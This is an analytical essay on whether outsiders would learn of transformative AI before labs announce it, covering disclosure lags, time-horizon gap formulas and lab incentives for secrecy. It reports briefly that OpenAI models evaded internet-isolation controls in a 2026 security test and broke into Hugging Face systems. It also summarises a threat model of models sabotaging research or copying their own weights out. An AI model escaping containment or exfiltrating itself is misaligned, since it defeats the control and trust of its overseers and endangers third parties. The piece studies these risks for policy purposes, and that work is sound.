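# Would the public get early warning of transformative AI before a lab announces it?

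## What would an early warning be, and who would have to receive it?

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A few companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models, and several openly aim to build systems smarter than people. Each new model exists inside its lab for a while before outsiders can use it, and often before they have heard of it. An early warning would mean that evidence of a transformative system reached people outside the lab before the lab announced it.

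The term "transformative AI" dates from 2016, when Karnofsky used it in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* to describe what concerned the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. It means AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence". A system might qualify by outperforming people in a wide array of jobs, or by making major contributions to science and engineering. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

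Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and a model that has just finished training has had none. People can only look at what it can do and judge what would follow if it were widely used, and their judgments will differ. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company did not officially call it AGI, but its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", as Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. If a lab's president and its official position can differ on launch day, an outsider working from partial information months earlier will not be able to settle whether a model is transformative. The outsider could get evidence of a capability, but would still have to judge whether its effects would be transformative.

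### One model's path from training to release

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for example to make it act as an assistant. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, and several laws use it to determine which models a lab has legal duties for. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

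OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), researchers first train and test the model in an environment cut off from the internet. Employees then use it in their ordinary work, where it can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. People and organisations outside the company get it last, and there is a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI publishes the main public document, a system card reporting its tests of the model's abilities and safety, as part of the move to external deployment, after employees have already been using the model.

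Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because its *System Card* (2026) dates some of the steps by which knowledge of the model spread. The people running the training knew first. Early signs of very strong general capabilities made Anthropic worry that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff at large use it. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, and the group who could know grew from a training team to much of the company. Labs save snapshots as training proceeds, and the version staff used in February was not the final one, so it can be hard even for insiders to date when a capability first existed.

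Some outsiders also knew before the announcement. Anthropic gave the model to external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. By late March early-access customers were trying it too. The public learned of it by accident on 26 March. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a draft blog post about Mythos was in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The publishing software made uploads public by default, and nobody had changed the setting. According to the draft, training was already complete. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model.

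Anthropic (2026) followed with its own announcement on 7 April, presenting Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The company published some 240 pages about the model but decided against making it generally available, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners could use it only for cybersecurity work.

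A newer model went on general release on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its filters detected a request about cybersecurity, a weaker model answered instead. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which lacked those filters. So even a member of the public with full access to a released model may not see what its weights can do.

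OpenAI told the public about Astra's cyber capability before launching the model. On 18 August 2026, it disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the unreleased model might meet the "Critical" threshold, a danger level for cyber capability in its own safety policy. On 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

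Some models may also never be released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect labs to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems deployed only internally, possibly for the systems' whole working life. A system that is never released has no launch day by which the public is certain to know about it.

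### Why the time before release matters

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argued that a powerful model still inside the lab can endanger people who have never used it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized the habit of concentrating safety checks just before release. METR argued that such checks suit cars and children's toys because those products mainly endanger the people who use them. If AI models could do harm only in the hands of customers, the public would lose little by first hearing of them at launch.

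METR gave three ways this could happen. A thief could take the weights and misuse them. Employees could misuse the model themselves, and society "probably does not want a few individuals" deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended and sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's machines, perhaps as early as training. Unlike the other two risks, theft remains possible after a lab stops using a model, for as long as the lab has the weights.

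METR argues that secrecy makes all this worse because people bear a risk they don't know about and haven't consented to, and they can't prepare for it. METR's example is an image generator with its safeguards removed. People who know one exists can be more skeptical of photographs, which makes them harder to fool.

METR asked labs to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, to publish their rules for disclosing them, and to protect whistleblowers much better. It did not conclude that labs should disclose everything to everyone. It conceded that hiding a model gives some protection against thieves, and it compared disclosure to the handling of newly found software flaws, where waiting to publish is often the responsible choice.

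In January 2025 this argument was mostly about what could happen. Later events support the part about models acting on their own. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release. That same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure that surfaced only in limited internal use, after pre-deployment tests had missed them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* now acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company's earlier *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development for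 any model at the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans".

Timing matters most if the lab uses the model mainly to build its successor. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Stix and colleagues describe a lab going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, out of public view. A few weeks' delay between a capability and its announcement is tolerable when progress is slow, but during an intelligence explosion the announced model could be several generations out of date by the time the public read about it. Anthropic's threshold for this kind of acceleration is the compression of two years of progress into one. The company judged that Mythos Preview had not reached it, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

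None of this settles whom a lab should tell. METR makes a good case that someone outside the lab needs to know early, but its concession about thieves is a reason to be careful about who that is.

### General and specific warnings

People who disagree about early signs of transformative AI are often arguing about different things, so both sides could be right. Some think the world will obviously see it coming, by which they mean that the trend is visible, since models improve, labs say where they are heading, and anybody can read the results. Others think the world will be caught unawares, by which they mean that outsiders won't know which lab has which capabilities, or how long it has had them.

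A general warning is evidence that AI as a whole is approaching a dangerous or transformative level. A specific warning is evidence that a particular lab has a particular capability it has not announced. The leaked Mythos draft gave a general warning when it predicted "an upcoming wave of models" that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. It also gave a specific warning, that Anthropic had finished training one such model.

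A general warning can justify a law, a research programme or a change of career, but it doesn't include a date or identify whom to inspect. A specific warning lets someone question a named company, or repair a system before a known attacker arrives. General warnings are also poor substitutes for specific ones when progress is uneven. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the trend of its earlier models, so an outsider who had carefully extrapolated that trend would have expected a weaker model.

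### What has to happen for a warning to work

A sign must exist, it must get out of the lab, and people must believe it early enough to matter.

The evidence needed for an early warning may not exist. Stix and colleagues point out that labs may discover what their systems can do largely by using them, and employees can't report a capability that the lab hasn't noticed. The capability might still leave traces in the world, such as a strange intrusion, but someone would have to connect them to a model.

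The Mythos leak loosely met all three conditions. The draft existed, a misconfigured setting exposed it, and readers had good reason to believe it because Anthropic confirmed the essentials when a reporter asked. If Anthropic had denied it, readers would have had to weigh an unpublished web page against the company's word. It is harder to say whether the news came early enough. It came twelve days before the announcement, which might be enough time for a security team to reorder its work but is far too little for a legislature to act.

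A warning needs all three conditions, so their chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70% chance of holding once the previous ones hold. The chance of a working warning is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Pessimists tend to reason this way. Optimists point to the many ways information can get out of a lab, including through employees, officials, outside testers, thieves and mistakes. If there are five routes and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This calculation assumes that the routes are independent, which they probably aren't, because a lab that wants secrecy can cut its staff's access, its outside testing and its early customers all at once.

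### Who would have to receive it

A secret can get out to rival labs, foreign intelligence services, governments, specialists or the general public without reaching the others, and there is no reason to expect the public to be among the first to learn it.

Governments may well be warned first. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic said it had briefed senior US officials on Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities before launching Project Glasswing, even though it was in a legal fight with the same government, which had tried to declare it a supply chain risk. But a warning to a government may reach only a few people in a cybersecurity agency, and they may have neither the authority to act on it nor permission to talk about it.

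Some specialists are outside evaluators who have access by agreement with a lab. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would work inside the company. Other specialists find information by chance, like the two security researchers, one at a security firm and one at a university, who separately located and reviewed Anthropic's open files. Specialists are few but important, because most people can't judge a claim about a model's abilities and will look to someone who can.

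Rivals sometimes learn about a model because its developer gives them access. Google, which trains its own frontier models, was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so it could work with Mythos Preview when the public could not. A rival that learns of a breakthrough may simply speed up its own work. Stix and colleagues list foreign states as possible thieves, along with competitors and terrorist groups, and a spy service that succeeds has strong reason to keep quiet.

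Who needs to receive a warning depends on its purpose. A warning meant to get software repaired has to reach the people who maintain it, and one meant to restrain a lab probably has to reach a government. METR argued that the public has a right to know what is going on, so that it can prepare and have a say. A briefing to officials does not satisfy that right. Some leaks would not reach the public either. If a foreign intelligence service had been the first to find Anthropic's open data store in March 2026, it would have been very unlikely to tell a journalist.

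## How long have labs held capabilities before announcing them?

The disclosure lag is the time between a capability first existing in a lab and the lab telling the public about it. Both ends are hard to date. The start could be when pretraining finishes, when staff begin using the model, or when somebody first notices what it can do, and these may be months apart. A lab may also announce a model long before releasing it. The announcement matters more than the release for early warning, because people can prepare for a model they can't yet use.

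Five cases since 2022 have dates good enough to compare.

| Case | Earliest known date inside the lab | First outside sign | Announcement | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About August 2022, end of pretraining | February 2023, in Microsoft's Bing chatbot | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Q*, later o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023 or earlier | November 2023, press reports | September 2024 | September 2024, as a preview |
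| Mathematics olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 or earlier | None known | July 2025 | Not planned for several months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026, first internal use | 26 March 2026, accidental leak | 7 April 2026 | Selected partners only |
| Research model behind a 3-SAT algorithm (Anthropic) | 16 October 2026, discovery of the algorithm | None known | 27 October 2026 | None at publication |

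### From GPT-4 to Mythos

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck Shlegeris and Anders, 2026) puts the end of GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before its release. A few outsiders knew about the model for much of that time. OpenAI began recruiting external experts to test it in August 2022, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that Claude researched and a person spot-checked. Some members of the public used GPT-4 before they had heard of it. Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023. Users could see that it was unusually capable, but they had to guess why until Microsoft confirmed in March that it had been running on GPT-4.

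Seven months is a high estimate, since GPT-4 still had to go through post-training. But people at OpenAI could probably tell fairly early that GPT-4 was qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected, and Shlegeris would have liked to know that at the time.

The o1 case is less clear. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which made it much better than earlier models in some areas, such as mathematics. In November 2023 the press reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which became o1, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Shlegeris and Anders therefore say that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. OpenAI probably had a model as good as o1 for less time than that, because it had most of a year after the reports to improve its work. But it had the method for at least ten months, since Q* already existed when the press reported on it.

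Leaks to the press in November 2023 revealed that OpenAI had something called Q* and that some people thought it was important, but the public couldn't test it or find out how good it was. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, got access to the smaller o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and to o1-preview on 3 September, nine days before the launch.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils held only days before. It also said that it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months, so the public heard about the capability long before being able to use it. The contest gives the result a date, but the model must have existed before the contest, and outsiders don't know for how long.

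Anthropic first used Claude Mythos Preview internally 30 days before the draft leaked and 42 days before it announced the model. Shlegeris and Anders say the evaluation results came out one month after internal deployment, but by Anthropic's dates the gap was six weeks. Even six weeks is an underestimate, because the training team had seen signs of the model's strength before the first internal use. The public could not use a newer model, Fable 5, until nine weeks after the announcement.

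### Proofs from unreleased models

In the second half of 2026, labs started to report what their unreleased models had done in mathematics while revealing little about the models. On 17 August, Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) covered an early example. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. By Anthropic's account, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The second attempt produced a new lower bound but did not prove the hypothesis.

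Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) lists a September proof by an internal OpenAI system that addressed the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a longstanding question about the equations of fluid motion. A broad batch of mathematical results followed in early October. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced three more, in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI had asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results and had taken their advice on how to release them, so at least a few academics knew before the public did.

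One of those three results refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and so did a paper from Anthropic. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and much of theoretical computer science relied on it. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. An internal research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (short chunks of text) in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation and published on 27 October, eleven days after the discovery and one day after OpenAI.

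The shortest lag in the record is eleven days, but it measures the delay in announcing a theorem, not the capability behind it. A model able to find the algorithm existed before 16 October, perhaps well before, and the paper describes it only as an internal Claude research model. Readers learned that Anthropic had a system that could refute a central conjecture without help, but not how large the model was, what else it could do or whether Anthropic meant to release it. The near-tie with OpenAI suggests that two labs had unreleased models at roughly the same level in October 2026, which an outsider could not have learned from any list of public models.

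The dates suggest that announcements have sped up. OpenAI took seven months to announce GPT-4 and ten to announce o1, while the later cases took between days and six weeks. The intervals between outside testing and launch also shortened. According to the compilation of testing timelines, outsiders were testing GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, and the evaluator Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch in February 2026. These intervals are minimums for how long the labs had the models, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. They may also have shrunk because labs gave evaluators less time. For many models, the labs disclosed no testing period.

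A more serious reason to distrust the trend is that the record includes only capabilities that a lab announced or somebody leaked. Any capability a lab is still withholding is missing, and it could have the longest lag of all. The recent cases are also things a lab might be glad to advertise, like an olympiad medal or a refuted conjecture. I expect a lab would be slower to announce, say, a better way of automating its own research. So the record is decent evidence that labs often disclose impressive results quickly, but weak evidence about how long they would withhold the capability that matters most.

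### Two estimates of the lag

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known figure in the AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. He didn't explain how he reached that range, but he said the essay had been in his drafts for a year, so he may have based it largely on GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4's gap of seven months is within the range, and o1's gap of ten months is just outside it. The gaps in later cases are well under three months, though some of the difference could come from the choice of start date. Kokotajlo counts from when the capability first exists, and nobody outside Anthropic knows that date for Mythos or the 3-SAT model.

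In 2026, Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagined choosing between a crystal ball showing everything he would know *n* months later and a job at a frontier lab with access to its private information. He asked what *n* would make the two equally useful to him for making AI go well. His median answer was 2.5 months. The lab employees he asked gave a similar median, though he would like somebody to run a proper survey.

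The two numbers measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that Shlegeris is more optimistic. Kokotajlo's number measures the delay in announcing capabilities, while Shlegeris's measures the value of several kinds of inside knowledge, with capabilities secondary. He cares most about how labs train their models to behave safely and how the people in charge react to bad news. Some of that may never become public, in which case it has no disclosure lag.

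Shlegeris's figure also depends on how much the outsider already knows. He talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours, including some that sound like leaks of important secrets, so someone who relies on newspapers would learn more from taking a job at a lab than he would. Even then, an employee would learn only some of one company's secrets. He reckons that a technical job at a lab would close more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

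Shlegeris and Anders think that lab employees no longer learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because competition makes labs release models soon after finishing them. They add that insiders can be wrong about their own products. ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it.

An episode from November 2026 counts somewhat against this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood and about as well informed as an outsider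 can be, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz replies that the labs had been saying this in public and that people should have listened. He has a point, but it is easier to discount a lab's statements than its data, which outsiders could not see.

Kokotajlo and Shlegeris both expect more secrecy around an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will hide the AGI for longer than they hide models today, while using it to build stronger ones. Shlegeris expects the employees' advantage to shrink for now and then to grow, perhaps by a lot, if one lab gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models.

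### From a lag to a capability gap

The capability gap, meaning the distance between a lab's best internal model and the best one the public knows of, depends on both how long the lab waits to announce a model and how fast models are improving. METR's time horizon is one way to measure this gap. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software.

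In its original data, METR found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November 2026 the doubling time was down to about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR study. If horizons keep doubling inside the lab while the public waits, the number of hidden doublings is the lag divided by the doubling time, and so:

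gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a 3-month lag, and task length doubling every 3.6 months, the lab is 3 ÷ 3.6 = 0.83 doublings ahead. Its best model can therefore handle tasks about 1.8 times (2^0.83) as long as the best public model can. Kokotajlo's range of lags gives the following gaps at three speeds of progress.

| Doubling time | Gap after a 3-month lag | Gap after a 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|
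| 7 months (2019–2025) | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 8 times | 512 times |

Suppose the best public model has a time horizon of 20 hours, or half a working week. At the current pace, a lab with a 9-month lag would have a model that can do tasks of about 113 hours, or nearly three weeks of work. If time horizons doubled every month, the same lag would give the lab a model that can do tasks of more than 10,000 hours, or around five years of one person's work. The public would fall further behind as progress sped up, even if labs became no more secretive.

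By the same calculation, the recent short lags look less reassuring. GPT-4's seven-month lag equaled one doubling at the old pace, and a doubling now takes about half that time. Anthropic's six-week lag with Mythos equals a gap of only 1.3 times at today's pace, but the gap would be 2.6 times if the doubling time fell to one month. To keep the gap from growing, labs would have to shorten the lag in proportion to the doubling time. That may be hard, because some of the delay comes from safety tests and reviews by people, who don't work faster just because the models do.

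### How far to trust the formula

The formula assumes that the lab's internal models improve at the same steady rate as the public ones. METR's 3.6-month doubling time comes from public models, and the internal rate may have changed by the time outsiders measure it. Mowshowitz argues, in discussing the Anthropic assessment, that the acceleration is clear once unreleased models are included, whereas the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of improvement. When progress is accelerating, outsiders may be using an outdated doubling time, which would make them underestimate the gap.

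Real progress also comes in jumps. A lab that has just announced its best model may have almost no unannounced capability, and one that has just finished training a much better model may be far ahead of what the formula predicts. Mythos Preview was above trend, so for those six weeks the gap was probably more than 1.3 times. The figures in the table are best read as averages over many releases.

The same multiple can also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.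 A 5.7-fold gap measures how much longer the tasks are, but it may represent a large or a small advance in ability, depending on the length of task the public model can already do.

Errors in estimating how long people take on each task matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty and found that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If that margin holds for the 3.6-month figure, the gap after nine months is between 4.8 and 6.9 times. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the gap, because the gap is a ratio and the factor cancels.

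It is harder to tell how well the horizons reflect ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant discrepancy would also cancel out, but Naam argues that it is widening, and that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If so, the doubling time for messy real work is longer than 3.6 months, and labs are hiding less than the table suggests.

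However, the formula tends to understate the labs' advantage, because it compares one model with another and ignores how much computing power each side can spend on running them. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that labs use their AIs with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. The figure is loose, but a lab that can run thousands of copies for weeks will get more out of a model than a customer will, even if both have the same weights.

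Measuring the gap would be better than calculating it, and METR's assessment came close by plotting some of Anthropic's internal models alongside the public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) noticed that two internal models shared dates with public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on the index METR used, which is about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year. But dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. If that is right, the comparison shows how much better the internal version was than the public one, and it can't show how far ahead Anthropic's next model was. METR may know more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

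## Why would a lab hide a breakthrough, and why would it announce one?

Labs often want people to know about their successes without learning how to copy them, as Anthropic's redactions suggest. They can do this, up to a point, by announcing a model without releasing it. A lab has to release a model to earn money from customers, but an announcement may be enough to impress investors, recruits or other scientists. Many of the usual reasons for keeping a model in-house therefore don't explain why a lab would hide that it exists.

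### Using the model or selling it

A lab might keep its best model to itself because the model is worth more for doing AI research than as a product. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and once led its post-training team, gave 2029 as his median estimate for when AI would fully automate his job. A lab whose models could do such work would get its next model sooner, and the one after that sooner still. Stix and colleagues think the income from selling access could soon look small compared with the value of this faster progress. Chips are also limited, so using them to serve customers leaves fewer for experiments.

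In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to build its own successors. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an internal system called Model 2 in an August risk report. Staff used it heavily, alongside Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. It appeared to be stronger than Mythos, though by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Stix and colleagues had predicted this kind of internal use. But Anthropic told the public about Model 2 when it had no product to sell,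 which seems inconsistent with a general preference for secrecy.

Labs release models mainly to keep customers, who leave when a rival has something better. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers poor growth by the company's standards. He blames it partly on several Claude models that people disliked and on OpenAI's Astra, which impressed them. If a few months of weaker products can slow growth that much, a lab that kept its best model off the market would lose a lot of revenue.

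A lab that is far enough ahead can reduce that cost by selling its second-best model, and it would lose few customers as long as that model matched what rivals offer. It could also use distillation, training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of the stronger one, to leave most of its chips free for research. The plan would fail if the strongest models had to learn from customers during use. Kokotajlo accepts in his AI Futures Project essay that learning from millions of customer interactions would be hard to conceal, but he still expects that a lab could keep AGI secret if it arrives in the next few years.

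### Rivals

News of a breakthrough is useful to competitors even without the technical details, because they learn that it is possible and that they are behind. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet partly because they fear that rivals would race harder to catch up. He used to share that fear, and thought openness would start a race that somebody would win by cutting corners on safety. He changed his mind because he now believes the race is happening anyway and rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever the leading lab announces. If he is right, secrecy helps the leading lab less than its executives expect, but they may still choose it because they fear a faster race.

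When a lab releases a model, rivals not only learn about it but can also buy access and use it in their own work. Stix and colleagues think this matters most if the first lab to reach AGI gets an advantage that nobody can overcome. A lab that believed in such an advantage would have little reason to let competitors use its best model while it was still working toward AGI.

However, labs also compete for credit and staff, and secrecy makes both harder to win. If Anthropic had kept its 3-SAT algorithm secret for six months, OpenAI would have received most of the credit for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers like to join well-known companies, so a lab that never shows its work will find it harder to hire them.

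These incentives to announce are weaker when the breakthrough is a better way to automate research, because the method is most valuable while nobody else has it. A lab that has it also needs fewer recruits, so it has less reason to attract them with an announcement.

### Governments, the public and thieves

A lab may also want to hide a breakthrough from the people who could stop it. In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo writes that the fears of an AGI project's leaders would include public backlash, general chaos and, privately, being shut down or slowed down. He cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off its money. A company may also worry that its own government might nationalise it, though officials might prefer to help keep the secret.

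A lab that warns people early can earn some trust, and a lab whose secret comes out later will probably face a worse backlash than if it had spoken up. Founders' habits matter too. Sam Altman at OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta have built their companies by launching products early and in public, and seem to like working that way. I don't put much weight on this, because people can drop a habit quickly when the stakes change.

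Fear of theft is a more respectable reason for silence. A hostile state that stole a model capable of AI research could quickly catch up with the leading lab, and a lab that tightens its security will probably also tell its staff to say less. But Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress and failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He expects the Chinese government to find out about an AGI project whether or not the American public does. In that case, silence would mostly keep the news from the public. He now favours publishing what the latest systems can do while keeping the weights secure, which would address much of the worry about theft.

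Labs also hold some models back for more ordinary reasons. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024. In the meantime, it used the early version for safety research. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator who thought the company lacked the computing power to serve it to everyone. An outsider who learns that a lab is holding a model back can't easily tell whether it is doing so out of caution, cost or strategy.

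### Would a clear leader go quiet?

Critics of the secrecy argument say that labs have so far been open, constantly releasing new models, publishing long documents about them and announcing discoveries within days. They see reason for this to continue, since a small lead gives little advantage when cheaper models can do most of the same work and close rivals can copy it. They also doubt that progress will come in a sudden jump, and argue that if it is gradual, each public model gives a fair idea of what the labs have internally.

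That last inference is weaker than it seems, because progress that is gradual inside a lab can still look sudden from outside if it speeds up while the time between releases stays the same.

A different problem with the critics' appeal to the record is that no lab has been safely ahead during the period it covers. Stix and colleagues accept that labs currently compete to release models, but argue that this "may quickly flip", with labs ceasing to share information and putting all their effort into reaching AGI first. Years of openness among closely matched competitors can neither refute nor support a prediction about what a lab would do without close competitors.

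The nearest thing to a test came in 2022. An Anthropic employee later said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May of that year, six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Nobody was selling a comparable chatbot, so Anthropic must have seen little risk in waiting, and it held the model back. OpenAI launched first and got the users and the fame. The episode suggests that labs do hold back when no competitor is forcing them to release, and that a lab can misjudge how much it will lose by waiting.

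The risk of hiding a breakthrough depends heavily on how secure the lab's lead is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance each month that a rival matches the hidden model. Over six months, the chance of losing the lead is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If the monthly chance is only 2%, the six-month chance is about 11%, and the lab might reasonably decide that half a year of private research is worth the risk.

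The lab would also have to know which of these positions it was in, which is harder when rivals can hide models too. Anyone at Anthropic who judged OpenAI by its public models could have thought Anthropic had months to publish the 3-SAT algorithm, but OpenAI published first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) described Anthropic as ahead of its competitors but said the lead "could be fleeting".

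I think a lab could plausibly switch from announcing breakthroughs to hiding them, but only if its lead were large and known to be large. No lab clearly had such a lead in 2026. Automated research is the most likely way to get one, because a lab that improves its models faster than everyone else will pull further ahead each month. The incentive to publish could therefore weaken at about the time the public most needs to know.

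### Who would pay for a secret project?

Investors care about revenue and the number of users, and it's hard to attract many users to a product you keep secret. A lab that had to keep raising money would have to keep showing people what the money had produced.

How much this constrains a lab depends on what an intelligence explosion would cost. Extrapolating from the cost of training runs gives anything from $70 million to $2 trillion, a range too wide to be very useful. A guess of $10 billion to $100 billion is near the middle on a logarithmic scale, where the midpoint is about $12 billion. Private investors have funded projects of that size before. The Gorgon gas project in Australia cost Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and their partners about $54 billion. But a lab hiding its breakthrough might have to raise the money without telling investors what they were buying, which a gas project doesn't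 have to do.

By late 2026, at least one lab, Anthropic, could pay for a project at the top of the guessed range without raising more from investors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion of it on hand before its shares went on sale. The sale in November brought in another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which also owns the AI lab xAI, had raised $75 billion in June.

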